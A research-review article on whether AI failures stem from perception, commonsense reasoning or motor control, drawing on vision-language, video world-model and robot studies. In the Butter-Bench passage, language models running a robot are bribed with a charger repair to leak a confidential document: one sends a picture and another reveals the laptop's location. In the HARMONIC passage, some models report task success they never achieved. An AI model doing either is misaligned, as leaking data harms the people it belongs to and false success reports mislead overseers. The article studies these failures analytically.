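$$|P \cup R| = |P| + |R| - |P \cap R| = 60 + 40 - 25 = 75.$$

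Of 100 errors, 35 can be fixed only by better visual information, 15 only by better reasoning, 25 by either and 25 by neither. Better visual information can therefore fix 60 per cent of the errors and better reasoning 40 per cent. These shares add up to 100 per cent only because the number of errors that either can fix happens to equal the number that neither can. For Qwen3-VL-2B on MME, the shares add up to 125 per cent.

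Improving either perception or reasoning can fix the same error. Suppose a model is asked whether it has rained recently, and its description of a street mentions puddles but no other useful clue. A better reasoner could infer rain from the puddles, but the original model could also get the answer if the description mentioned people shaking out umbrellas. The question of which failure caused the error has no useful answer here. Similarly, either of Waymo's repairs might have prevented the crash with the utility pole.

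PARA tries the two repairs separately, so an error that requires both a better description and a better reasoner will remain after either one. The 25 errors that neither repair fixes therefore don't necessarily have a third cause.

Repairing one ability without affecting the other is also hard, because a model can lose track of a picture as it reasons. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, GPT-5 labelled 55 per cent of the failures of a model called Vision-R1 as perception errors and 33 per cent as logical errors. The researchers then stopped the model at several points in its reasoning and made it answer immediately. For about a third of the perception errors, at least one of these early answers was right. Some were probably right by luck, since the model had several tries, so the share of perception errors that arose during reasoning is probably lower. But luck is unlikely to explain them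 all, because showing the model the image again during its reasoning also raised accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points.

### What descriptions leave out

Written descriptions substitute well for some pictures and badly for others. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) replaced the images in several benchmarks with captions and gave them to the same model. Scores fell by less than 6.35 per cent on MathVista and two other popular benchmarks. On VisReason, a new set of tasks such as spotting the differences between two pictures, the score fell by 48 per cent (this must be a relative fall, because no model scored above 47.5 per cent with the images). Someone who describes two busy pictures without knowing the question is unlikely to mention the one small detail that differs.

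The describer may also have the same biases as the target model. If it describes a picture of a five-legged dog as "a dog", the target model will still answer "four" when asked how many legs it has, and it will seem that better visual information could not correct the error.

Having a model describe images in its own words helped in one study but not in others. Wang and colleagues found gains of 11 to 13 percentage points, while Yang and colleagues found small losses when the description replaced the image. In *Do You See Me*, Kanade and Ganu (2025) asked models to redraw a picture as computer code before answering a question about it. This generally didn't help and often made the answers worse, because the redrawn pictures had the wrong shapes or orientations. The number of pictures may explain the difference. An abstract puzzle contains several, and describing them one at a time means the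 model doesn't have to handle them all at once. With a single picture there is no such benefit, and the model's mistakes carry over into its description.

PARA also begins with wrong answers, so it cannot detect misperceptions behind right ones. Kanade and Ganu looked for these in 150 picture puzzles of the kind used in IQ tests. The best model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 41 per cent. They read its reasoning and found that 29 per cent of its right answers involved a perception error and only 55 per cent involved no error of any kind. The sample is small (about 18 and 34 of 62 right answers), and the model is old. Still, a model that misreads a diagram and picks the right option by luck may fail when the diagram changes.

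Kanade and Ganu then built a larger test of basic visual skills, such as counting shapes and completing partly drawn ones. Seven people averaged 96 per cent, while the best model scored about 50 per cent.

### What training improves

Repairs made during training provide another kind of evidence, because they change the model itself instead of lending it another model's abilities. Developers now improve much of a model's reasoning through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each question several times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Yang and colleagues compared the gains from this training with the headroom each model had beforehand. They used perceptual headroom and a second measure, the share of correctable errors that better reasoning corrects:

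$$\frac{|R|}{|P \cup R|}.$$

In the invented example, this is 40/75, or 53 per cent. Across two model sizes and several training methods, the gains were smaller on benchmarks with large perceptual headroom and larger on those where this second measure was high. These two trends are partly the same finding, because the second measure falls when more errors can be fixed only with better visual information. Both are trends across benchmarks and don't predict the result for a single task.

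Yang and colleagues' explanation is that the reward depends on the final answer. If an attempt fails, the score does not indicate whether the model looked at the wrong part of the image or reasoned badly about the right part. They therefore designed a training method that acts on attention directly. The model makes eight attempts at a question, and training pushes the weaker attempts to distribute their attention over the image as the best attempt did. For attempt $i$, the method adds a penalty of

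$$w_i \, D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p_i, p^*), \qquad w_i = \max(-A_i, 0),$$

where $p_i$ is the attempt's attention to each part of the image, $p^*$ is the best attempt's, and $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ measures how far apart they are. $A_i$ is the attempt's score relative to the group, so only attempts with below-average scores incur the penalty.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-VL-2B's average score on seven benchmarks from 44.0 to 46.5, and the new method raised it to 49.4. On PerceptionBench, which tests fine visual detail, ordinary training lowered the score from 22.7 to 21.3, while the new method raised it to 24.4. The new method's average fell to 45.5 when the target was a randomly chosen attempt instead of the best one, so the gain depended on where the model learned to look. The reported results come from one random seed, so differences of about a point may be chance.

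Guiding attention also improved the model's performance on math problems. On MATH-Vision, a set of problems with diagrams, the model scored 13.5 before training, 18.1 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 21.1 with the new method. The three-point gain over ordinary reinforcement learning is about as large as the gain on PerceptionBench. A method aimed at perception can therefore prevent errors that look like bad reasoning, at least when the problem comes with a picture.

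*From Seeing to Thinking* trained perception separately, using questions chosen by much the same logic as PARA. The researchers generated questions about 15,000 captioned photographs and kept those that a model answered wrongly from the photograph but correctly from the caption. They trained models in three stages, first on these questions, then on text-only mathematics, and finally on problems that combine images with reasoning. For comparison, they trained other copies on all the material mixed together.

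Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 45.2 per cent on visual mathematics before training, 49.6 after mixed training and 51.1 after staged training, which also produced shorter answers. However, the researchers trained the vision encoder only in the staged version, so some of the advantage may come from the encoder rather than the stages.

The comparison of different orders avoids this problem. The older Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored about the same on visual mathematics whether perception or text reasoning came first (42.3 and 42.9 per cent), provided that the combined problems came last. It scored 37.7 per cent when the combined problems came first and perception last. This pattern would be expected if perception and text reasoning were separate abilities and visual problems required both. The effect was much weaker in Qwen3-VL-8B, where reversing the order lowered the score by about one point.

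In the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5 was used as a judge and attributed 86.9 per cent of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers on visual mathematics to misperception. People agreed with 33 of the 40 judgements they checked. But in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training on reasoning data alone produced 6.0 of the 7.4 points gained on one mathematics benchmark and about 10 of the 11 points gained on another, more than one would expect if most errors could be fixed only by improving perception. The two results don't contradict each other, because they concern different models, but they suggest that better reasoning can also correct many errors that start with a misreading.

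Reasoning training without the perception questions also lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on MMStar, a general visual benchmark, by 1.6 points, and adding the questions recovered most of the loss. Perception improves slowly even when researchers train it directly. Kanade and Ganu trained the same model on about 67,000 examples similar to their own test, and its score rose from 41 to 52 per cent, still far below the human average.

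In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of sight and reasoning by controlling the text a language model was trained on before it received any images. They trained language models of different sizes on text alone, attached a vision encoder to each, and tested the combined models on 16 visual benchmarks. In one experiment, they trained 16 copies of a model, each on a single kind of text such as code, law, food or mathematics, and compared how well the copies handled images afterwards.

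Han and colleagues found that models' ability to reason about images came mainly from code, mathematics and academic writing, and kept improving as the share of such text grew. Text describing how things look was also essential, but a small amount was enough. Perception came from a broad mix of text rather than any one kind, and was more sensitive to the choice of vision encoder and to the visual examples used in later training. They call both abilities "priors", meaning knowledge acquired from text that helps with images, which is broader than an expectation about the case at hand.

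This is fairly direct evidence for the mixed view. A model that learns to reason from computer code gets better at reasoning about pictures, so weak reasoning can cause errors with both text and images. The same training improves the reading of fine detail much less, so that problem needs a separate fix. The separation may be partly due to the design, since Han and colleagues joined an already trained encoder to an already trained language model. A model that learned from images and text together from the start might divide its abilities differently. Their benchmarks also measure general skill, and a model can improve a great deal on them and still make commonsense errors, such as recommending walking to the car wash.

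## Video tests of object permanence and physics

Video allows a narrower test than these general benchmarks. Object permanence, the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight, belongs to both perception and common sense. Suppose a cyclist rides behind a parked van. A driverless car's tracking software can keep her on its list of objects by estimating her position from where it last detected her:

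$$\hat{x}(t) = x_0 + v\,(t - t_0),$$

where $x_0$ and $v$ are her position and velocity at time $t_0$. If the software deletes her as soon as the sensors lose her, the list is wrong, which is a perception failure. If she is still on the list but the planner treats the road beyond the van as clear, that is a commonsense failure.

The tracker needs some common sense too, because how long it should keep tracking a hidden object depends on what the object is. A parked car will probably still be there in ten minutes, but a cyclist may have turned onto another street. Self-driving cars face such problems in practice, for example when passing traffic hides a traffic officer. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 lost her tracking history whenever it reclassified her.

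### Measuring surprise

Because babies can't say what they expect, developmental psychologists show them two matched events, one possible and one impossible, and time how long they look at each. If babies look longer at the impossible event, it probably violated an expectation. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this research and reports that infants represent hidden objects from about three and a half months.

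Researchers have adapted this violation-of-expectation method for AI. They can simply ask a vision-language model whether a video is physically possible. For a model that predicts video, they use its prediction error as a measure of "surprise". They cut the video into overlapping windows, have the model predict the later part of each window from the earlier part, and average the errors:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{w=1}^{N} \lVert \hat{z}_w - z_w \rVert,$$

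where $\hat{z}_w$ is the prediction for window $w$, $z_w$ is what the window actually contained, and $N$ is the number of windows. The model gets a pair right if the impossible video has the higher $S$.

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, a benchmark from Meta, made four videos of each scene. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick in its way:

| | Ball goes straight on | Ball changes direction |
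|---|---|---|
| No brick | possible | impossible |
| Brick in the path | impossible | possible |

Suppose a model's predictions don't depend on the brick but are worse when the ball changes direction, so that its error $S$ is 0.40 when the ball goes straight and 0.46 when it turns (invented numbers). The model gets the pair without the brick right, because the impossible video has the higher error, but gets the pair with the brick wrong, because there the possible video has the higher error. Its score is 50 per cent, the same as guessing. It can get both pairs right only if its predictions depend on the brick.

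The main set has 253 such scenes. They test permanence, solidity, continuity (objects don't jump from place to place) and immutability (objects keep their shape). In every scene something goes out of view, sometimes because the camera moves. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for people, two vision-language models (Gemini and GPT-4o), and three models that predict video (Meta's V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2, and NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict1).

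| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| GPT-4o | – | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| Cosmos-Predict1 | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |

Even these low scores overstate the models' performance. Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and chose the best run separately for each column except the held-out set. They also chose the best run separately for the easy, medium and hard parts of the main set, which is why GPT-4o's overall score is lower than its score on any of the three parts. If a model guessed on all 506 pairs, the best of 12 independent runs would average about 53.6 per cent, so V-JEPA's 53.8 is not evidence of understanding. V-JEPA 2's 57.5 probably reflects some understanding, but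 it had the easier task of comparing two videos, while people judged one at a time.

Newer research systems have not done much better. *PhiZero* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 56.3 per cent, the highest score in a comparison that leaves out V-JEPA 2. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained probes on the internal features of several video models and got roughly 55 to 68 per cent on the four principles. The commercial models in the table are from 2024 and 2025, and their successors may score higher.

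Vision-language models also tend to judge implausible videos plausible. In *PhyDetEx* (2025), MiniCPM-V 4.5 was right about 98.9 per cent of the plausible videos in one set but very few of the implausible ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in *TRAVL* (2025), answered 41 per cent of multiple-choice questions about implausible videos correctly. In *PhysMRV*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) attribute such errors to a prior learned from videos of mostly physically possible events, which leads models to favour an ordinary interpretation over what the clip shows. This would be the same kind of error as saying that a five-legged dog has four legs. But these scores can't distinguish that explanation from a failure to register the impossible event, which would also lead a model to call the video plausible. Many models receive only a sample of the frames, so they could miss the event.

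### LeCun's proposal and V-JEPA 2

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed building AI around a world model, a component that learns to predict how the world changes. It would fill in facts about the present that perception has not supplied and predict what may happen next. In his view, common sense consists largely of models that distinguish the likely from the impossible. The world model should infer the presence of the cyclist behind the van and predict the danger of driving into her path. If LeCun is right, one component would prevent both kinds of failure, so his proposal applies the single-cause view to the design of AI.

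LeCun also argued that a model should not try to predict every pixel, because much of the detail in a video, such as the movement of leaves, is unpredictable and unimportant. V-JEPA 2 follows this advice. During training it receives a video with parts hidden and predicts the features of those parts, by minimizing

$$\lVert P(E(x_{\text{visible}})) - z_{\text{hidden}} \rVert_1,$$

where the encoder $E$ turns the visible parts into features, $P$ is the predictor, and a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes the target $z_{\text{hidden}}$ from the complete video. Nothing in this formula mentions objects. The hope is that the model learns permanence because keeping track of hidden things improves its predictions.

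Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested whether it does. They rendered scenes in which a ball moves along a straight line, and then hid the strip containing its path from the model. In one version of each scene the ball continued inside the strip, and in the other it vanished. They compared V-JEPA 2's prediction for the strip, $\hat{z}$, with the encoder's features for the two versions:

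$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat{z} - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert_1 - \lVert \hat{z} - z_{\text{present}} \rVert_1}{\lVert z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert_1}.$$

A positive $e$ means that the prediction is closer to the version with the ball. For the middle-sized of the three released models, $e$ was positive in 92 per cent of 60 scenes just after the ball disappeared from view, and in none of them about a quarter of a second later. The average $e$ fell only from 0.014 to −0.030, compared with −0.094 when there had never been a ball, so a trace of the ball remained but was too weak to make $e$ positive. When the ball was stationary, the same model's prediction was closer to the version with the ball in 41 per cent of scenes on average.

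The result depends partly on the test. When Xie and Alanwar also hid most of the rest of the picture, as in V-JEPA 2's training, the middle-sized model kept track of the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, but the other two models still lost track of it.

They then used probes like those in the counting studies to find where the system lost information about the ball. For 3.5 seconds after a box closed over the ball, a probe could still identify the box's contents from the encoder's features with at least 91 per cent accuracy. The encoder processes the whole clip at once, including the frames before the box closed, so this isn't memory in the ordinary sense. When applied to the predictor's output half a second after the box closed, the same probe found the ball in only 2 per cent of scenes. As with many of the miscounted pictures, the information was available but a later part of the system did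 not use it.

Film of real hands gave a different result. Xie and Alanwar digitally added a coin to the open palm, and a probe on the encoder's features detected it with 75 to 89 per cent accuracy. After the hand closed, accuracy fell to between 56 and 59 per cent, so the features no longer held most of the information about the coin. The errors with the hidden coin and with a ball hidden in a box look alike, but they arose in different parts of the model. Training the predictor alone, for 3,000 steps on artificial scenes with boxes, fixed the error with the ball, but fixing the error with the coin required training the encoder as well.

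A model's score on the original IntPhys can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to whether it keeps track of hidden objects. Training on boxes raised the middle-sized model's score from 84.2 to 93.3 per cent, but similar training without the hidden box contents raised it to about 94 per cent, and training on scenes in which every object jumped to a random place in every frame raised it to 88.7 per cent. The training that repaired the coin lowered the score to about 30 per cent, well below chance. These results don't show that learning permanence improves physical understanding in general, and V-JEPA's 98.3 per cent doesn't prove that it keeps track of hidden objects.

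Zhang and colleagues trained a video generator on object permanence. A generator has to show what happens next instead of judging a finished video. In one of their tasks, two marked boxes close over different objects and swap places, and the model must show each object in the right box when the boxes reopen. They made 1.5 million training clips from 150 such tasks. In blind comparisons by 20 people, their model ranked first among the four models that continue a given video and third among all 14, behind two commercial systems. These rankings don't show how often a model's physics was right. The test scenes also came from the same 150 tasks as the training clips, so it's unclear how far the improvement extends to new situations.

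### Training physical common sense directly

In *Cosmos-Reason1*, Azzolini, Bai and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA developed vision-language models intended for robots and vehicles. They defined physical common sense and embodied reasoning separately and assembled training data and tests for each. They trained the models first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning.

NVIDIA prepared training data for both physical common sense and embodied decisions, such as what a robot should do next, so a model that improved at both would not show that learning one had helped with the other. To test that, researchers would need to train a copy of the model on physical common sense alone and then test it on embodied decisions. They could also test the same copy on a text-only benchmark like CORE-100.

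Without retraining the later Cosmos-Reason2, *PhysMRV* gave it physical rules and descriptions of similar events before it judged a video. Its accuracy improved, as did the accuracy of three other model families. Specialized training had evidently not made such help unnecessary for Cosmos-Reason2, but the improvement doesn't show whether the model lacked the rules or failed to apply them.

### Objections to learning physics from video

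One objection to LeCun's proposal is that a model can predict video well without acquiring concepts such as "object" or "solid". *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined this with Physion, a set of short videos in which the viewer must predict whether two objects will touch. Classifiers trained on V-JEPA 2's features got 73.2 per cent right, and people got 74.2 per cent. But people did better with dominoes (68.7 against 58.2 per cent), while the model did better with linked objects (75.6 against 63.8 per cent). Li and colleagues suggest that the model relies more on regularities in the visible scene than on working out what will happen.

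Their main evidence is that the model's majority answer differed from people's on 26.4 per cent of the videos, whereas two halves of the human sample differed on only 4.8 per cent. This somewhat overstates the contrast, because each half pooled the answers of about 50 people, which hides much of the disagreement between individuals. The model and the people also evidently made errors on some of the same videos, since they would have differed on about 39 per cent if their errors had been independent.

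Training on more video may not help either. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50 per cent on IntPhys 2, while V-JEPA 2, trained on over 1.7 million hours of video, scored 52 per cent. Su and colleagues suggest that children also learn physics by moving and handling things, so models may need records of actions as well as images. This is plausible, but every model scored too close to chance for the experiment to show which kind of data would help.

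Language models raise a different difficulty because they acquire a good deal of physical knowledge without learning to predict video. *INTUIT* (Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues) gave models and 147 people short stories about physical and social situations. In one, someone either puts down a glass ornament gently or drops it, and the reader must predict the outcome. On stories that required one inference, GPT-4o scored about three percentage points below people overall, but did notably worse when the answer depended on an object's function.

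On IntPhys 2, the same model scored 53.8 per cent and people scored 96.4. The two tests differ in much besides the use of video, so the gaps between model and human scores are not directly comparable. Still, the contrast suggests that a model can answer many written questions about falling ornaments correctly and be unable to detect an impossible event in a video. That is easier to explain if perception failures and commonsense failures have at least partly separate causes. It doesn't show that text alone is enough to learn commonsense physics, since GPT-4o was also trained on images.

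### A test that would support a single cause

The car wash question is one possible link between the two kinds of failure. If the owner walks to the car wash, the car stays at home, so a model has to keep track of an object that isn't there. Questions like this, about whether an object is present, were the hardest in CORE-100.

Researchers could train a vision-language model on silent videos of hidden objects and then give it those questions as text. For comparison, they could train a second copy on equally varied videos in which objects jump about at random, as Xie and Alanwar did. If only the first copy improved, both when the car was needed and when it wasn't, that would strongly support a single cause, because a narrow repair to perception would have carried over to common sense. V-JEPA 2 can't take this test by itself because it produces features instead of words. The training would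 also have to change the language model, not just the vision encoder.

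## Household and laboratory robots run by language models

A robot can fail at movement as well as at perception or reasoning. Most people know robots from short videos, which are weak evidence of what a robot can do or why it failed.

### What a film can prove

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models at the company Andon Labs drove a small wheeled robot near stairs. At first the robot went down them, and this stopped only after the researchers told the model that it had wheels. The model also often mistook stairs for ramps. When it did recognize stairs and moved closer to photograph them as a warning, it controlled the robot so poorly that the robot drove off the edge. The falls would have looked much the same, but their causes were a missing fact about the robot's body, a misread image and poor control.

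A single failure also doesn't show how often that kind of failure happens. During early development, the robot's charging dock malfunctioned while its battery was running down. Claude Sonnet 3.5, which was directing the robot, responded with pages of melodrama, including lyrics for a musical about docking. The researchers could not reproduce this with newer models.

Collecting many recordings doesn't solve the problem. *Enhancing Robot Safety via MLLM-Based Semantic Interpretation of Failure Data* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to infer causes from 1,500 dashcam recordings, and about 35 per cent of the incidents fell into a category for following too closely. But every recording showed a collision or near miss, so this figure doesn't show how often following too closely leads to one. The causes are also only the model's hypotheses.

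Understanding Robots' *This startup thinks home robots need a personality* describes a promotional video in which Voxel, a household robot, waters a plant. But T3's *I want this droid butler* reports that some of Voxel's demonstrations involve a human operator, so the video alone doesn't show that the robot can water plants by itself.

Even without an operator, a company can choose which attempt to publish. If a robot succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

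$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

A robot that works one time in ten has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, which is enough to produce a good film. Repeated trials that include the failures are much better evidence than a film of one success.

### Language models in charge of a simple robot

Companies such as Figure and Google DeepMind use a language model to plan what a robot should do and a vision-language-action (VLA) model to carry out the movements. Sharrock and colleagues wanted to test the planner alone, so they chose a robot with wheels, a camera, lidar and a tray, but no arms. The robot's own software builds a map and avoids obstacles. The language model receives photographs and the map, then picks one action at a time, such as turning 45 degrees, driving to a point on the map or sending someone a message.

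The robot's job was to deliver butter in an office. Each model made five attempts at each of six tasks. Three people did the same tasks by remote control, with the same tools and without knowing the layout. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini ER 1.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
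| Identify the one with butter | 100 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 80 | 40 |
| Notice that the recipient has left | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait until someone takes the butter | 67 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Reach the kitchen in short moves | 100 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete the whole delivery | 100 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| **Average** | 95 | 40 | 27 | 37 | 30 | 23 | 7 |

Five attempts per model are too few to rank the models, since one that succeeds 45 per cent of the time will still fail all five about 5 per cent of the time. But the models failed to detect that the recipient had left his desk in all 30 attempts, which is hard to attribute to chance.

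Sharrock and colleagues call this a failure of social understanding. It also resembles the car wash question, because a delivery needs a person at the desk just as a car wash needs a car. A model might have overlooked the need for someone to be there, but the robot photographed its surroundings after each movement, so the model might instead have misread the picture of the desk. Asking each model afterwards whether anyone was at the desk would help distinguish these two explanations.

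The models were also bad at waiting. Grok 4 sent the robot to its charger six seconds after announcing that the butter had arrived. The instructions may have contributed by telling the models that everyone was very busy and that they should ask questions only when necessary. People did worse on this task than on any other, which also suggests that the task was unclear.

The clearest spatial failures came on the way to the kitchen, when the robot could travel at most four metres per move. The models repeatedly chose points on a straight line to the kitchen, regardless of the walls. Claude Opus 4.1 reached it in three of five attempts, but the researchers attribute this to luck, because failed moves could make the robot drift around the corner until the kitchen was within range.

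In another attempt, Claude Opus 4.1 had to identify which of three packages held butter. It correctly identified a paper bag as the likely one and tried to get a better view. It turned the robot 45 degrees to the right, found that this was too far, and then turned it 90 degrees to the left twice. The robot ended up facing 135 degrees to the left of its starting direction, and the model reported that it was lost. The attempt counts as a failure, although the guess about the bag was right. The model had lost track of the robot's heading, which is a different error from misreading a label or lacking knowledge about butter.

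After reading the models' reasoning, Sharrock and colleagues concluded that there was no single bottleneck. They listed the main weakness as social understanding for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, images for GPT-5, and spatial reasoning for Gemini ER 1.5. This fits the separate-causes and mixed views better than the single-cause view. The labels are rough, though. GPT-5 had the second-best score at identifying the butter from photographs, despite its listed weakness.

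Google trained Gemini ER 1.5 specifically to reason about the physical world, but it succeeded in eight of 30 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 12. The researchers take this as a sign that such training doesn't improve practical intelligence. However, the gap is small, and Gemini ER 1.5 may be based on the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini ER 1.5 also failed three complete deliveries because it asked too many questions, the opposite of Grok 4's mistake.

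A safety test shows how a perception failure can look like poor judgement. The researchers made it seem that the robot's battery was low and its charger broken, then offered to fix the charger in exchange for pictures of a confidential document on a laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture, but it described the screen as an email inbox, so it may not have recognized what was there. GPT-5 refused to share the text but told the user where to find the laptop. A sharper image might have prevented Claude's mistake but not GPT-5's, since GPT-5 had already recognized that the screen was sensitive.

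These models date from 2025, and their successors may score higher.

### Planning errors when recognition is easy

In *Why Cognitive Robotics Matters*, Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues (2026) removed most of the visual difficulty. Their robot identifies objects by printed markers, and the planner receives data about the detected objects. In the test, a ship's mechanic reports that an engine is overheating, and the robot has to suggest causes and then fetch a new thermostat from the stores.

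The robot runs on HARMONIC, a system that lets researchers swap planners without changing anything else. Its usual planner, OntoAgent, works from an explicit model of the domain and written procedures. Before each step, it checks whether it has the information it needs and asks a teammate if it doesn't. Oruganti and colleagues replaced OntoAgent with six language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The team includes the researchers who built OntoAgent, and they used its behaviour as the standard for judging the others, so its perfect score doesn't show that it is reliable in general.

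Each of the six language models had five trials with only its own knowledge and five in which it could also look up plain-English versions of OntoAgent's procedures. The table gives the percentage of trials across all the models.

| | Own knowledge | With procedures available |
|---|---|---|
| Acted before confirming the part's features and location | 100 | 60 |
| Invented features of the part | 100 | 57 |
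| Chose the right search command | 57 | 93 |
| Completed the task | 47 | 83 |

Choosing the wrong search command is a good example of a commonsense failure. One command makes the robot look for the part as it drives and stop when it finds it. The other sends the robot along a stored route and relies on the language model to notice the part and tell the robot to stop. The command descriptions explained this difference, but some models still chose the stored route. They could not respond fast enough, so the robot drove past the part. All 15 trials using the stored route failed, and in four of them the model reported success without having found the part.

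Better recognition would not have prevented these failures, because the models already had the facts but failed to infer a consequence of them. This is what we would expect if perception and commonsense failures had separate causes. The trial can't rule out a shared cause, though, because it did not include comparable perception errors that might have come from the same source.

Oruganti and colleagues conclude that the deficits are architectural, because they persisted even when the models had equivalent knowledge. But the models saw the procedures only if they looked them up, and GPT-5 Mini never did. It improved anyway, so the content of the procedures can't explain its gain. Claude Opus 4.6 is better evidence for their conclusion, because it looked up the diagnostic procedure every time but never followed it.

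Some of the measures also score similarity to OntoAgent rather than success. The researchers penalised models for checking the engine's service log before suggesting causes, which a human mechanic might reasonably do. Acting early often did not prevent success. With the procedures available, 60 per cent of trials included a premature action and 83 per cent ended in success, so at least 43 per cent had both. Early action could matter much more where a wrong move causes damage.

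### Reaching the right object and failing to grasp it

In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested robots with arms on INT-ACT, a set of 50 simulated tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate. Some tasks had unfamiliar objects, reworded instructions or distracting items. In each trial, they recorded whether the gripper came close to the right object (which they call correct intention), whether it grasped the object, and whether the robot completed the task. The table gives average percentages for the VLAs they tested, including two versions of $\pi_0$, a model from Physical Intelligence.

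| | Approached the right object | Grasped it | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$, trained on one robot dataset | 89.5 | 66.7 | 48.9 |
| $\pi_0$, trained on other robot data first | 84.5 | 54.4 | 30.4 |
| Magma | 85.4 | 46.5 | 21.6 |
| SpatialVLA | 69.6 | 41.3 | 21.5 |

If a robot must approach an object before grasping it, and grasp it before completing the task, the success rate is a product of three factors:

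$$P(\text{complete}) = P(\text{approach}) \times P(\text{grasp} \mid \text{approach}) \times P(\text{complete} \mid \text{grasp}).$$

For Magma this is roughly $0.854 \times 0.545 \times 0.465 = 0.216$. Choosing the right object more often would help Magma far less than improving its execution. If it always approached the right object and the other factors stayed the same, it would complete about 25 per cent of tasks, compared with 85 per cent if it always succeeded after approaching the right object.

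Execution is difficult because a small error in any movement can ruin the attempt, even if the model has identified the object and understood the instruction. To move a carrot to a plate, the arm has to stop at the right height, turn the gripper across the carrot's narrow side, close it without pushing the carrot away, and keep hold of it on the way.

This is good evidence that motor control is a third source of error, separate from perception and common sense, so robot fumbles are poor evidence that the other two share a cause. But the model is credited with the correct intention if the gripper merely passes near the right object, which may happen by chance in a scene with few objects. The model may also have identified the carrot but misjudged its position by a few centimetres, which would be a perception failure. To distinguish this from a motor error, researchers could give the model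 the carrot's exact position and see whether its grasp improved.

The three sources are also not independent in these models. In some cases, the rate of successful grasps changed by up to 40 per cent when only the destination changed. Picking up a carrot should take the same movement whether it is going on a plate or a keyboard. Fang and colleagues suggest that the models' planning and movement are too closely coupled, so a change that should matter only after the grasp can disrupt it.

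Unfamiliarity explains less of the models' success or failure at grasping than Marcus's account would suggest. The researchers checked in advance which objects appeared in the robot training data. Models generally grasped a Coke can, which was absent from the data, more often than a carrot, which was common in it. The can's shape may have been easier to hold. The results for SpatialVLA fit Marcus's account better. SpatialVLA approached the right object every time in the original tasks, but only 18 per cent of the time when both the object and its destination were unfamiliar.

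More robot data didn't help in this test either. The version of $\pi_0$ first trained on other robot data did worse than the version trained on one dataset alone. This result is still consistent with a robot data gap, because recordings from other settings may be a poor substitute for relevant ones.

The errors most like those in the car wash question appeared when Fang and colleagues added misleading objects. When an instruction referred to a carrot as a rabbit's favourite vegetable, the robots rarely tried to take the wrong object, but they did so much more often when a toy rabbit was also on the table. All the models also made errors when told to move orange juice with an orange nearby. Fang and colleagues say that expectations from language overrode the visual input, much as the usual number of something can override the number shown in a picture. These cases offer some support for a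 shared cause, since a strong association outweighed the decisive fact, as the short distance did in the car wash question.

### Whether robots repeat memorised movements

Many VLAs score above 90 per cent on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks. But the test tasks are the same as the training tasks except for slight changes in where the objects start, so a model can do well by repeating movements it has learned.

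In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for this with larger changes. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the robot still moved its gripper to where the bottle usually stood and closed it on empty air. When they put a can of soup in the bottle's place, the robot took the soup. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the robot still picked up the salad dressing.

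Some of these results are more informative than others. A model trained only on successful movements has probably never learned to refuse, which is the correct response to a nonsense instruction or a missing object. Moving an object is a fairer test because the robot can still complete the task. When Zhou and colleagues moved objects more than 0.2 units in the simulator, the success rates of $\pi_0$ and another model, OpenVLA, fell to zero. The newer $\pi_{0.5}$ tolerated somewhat larger shifts and succeeded 38 per cent of the time in one group of tasks with changed positions.

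In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) also found that models reached for objects in their old positions, although extra objects in the scene often made little difference. Most models still did fairly well when instructions were reworded, but this wasn't good evidence that they followed the instructions, because OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, did about as well on one group of tasks when the instruction was blank. When the researchers asked for tomato sauce instead of the usual soup, success fell almost to zero, and models tended to carry out the original task.

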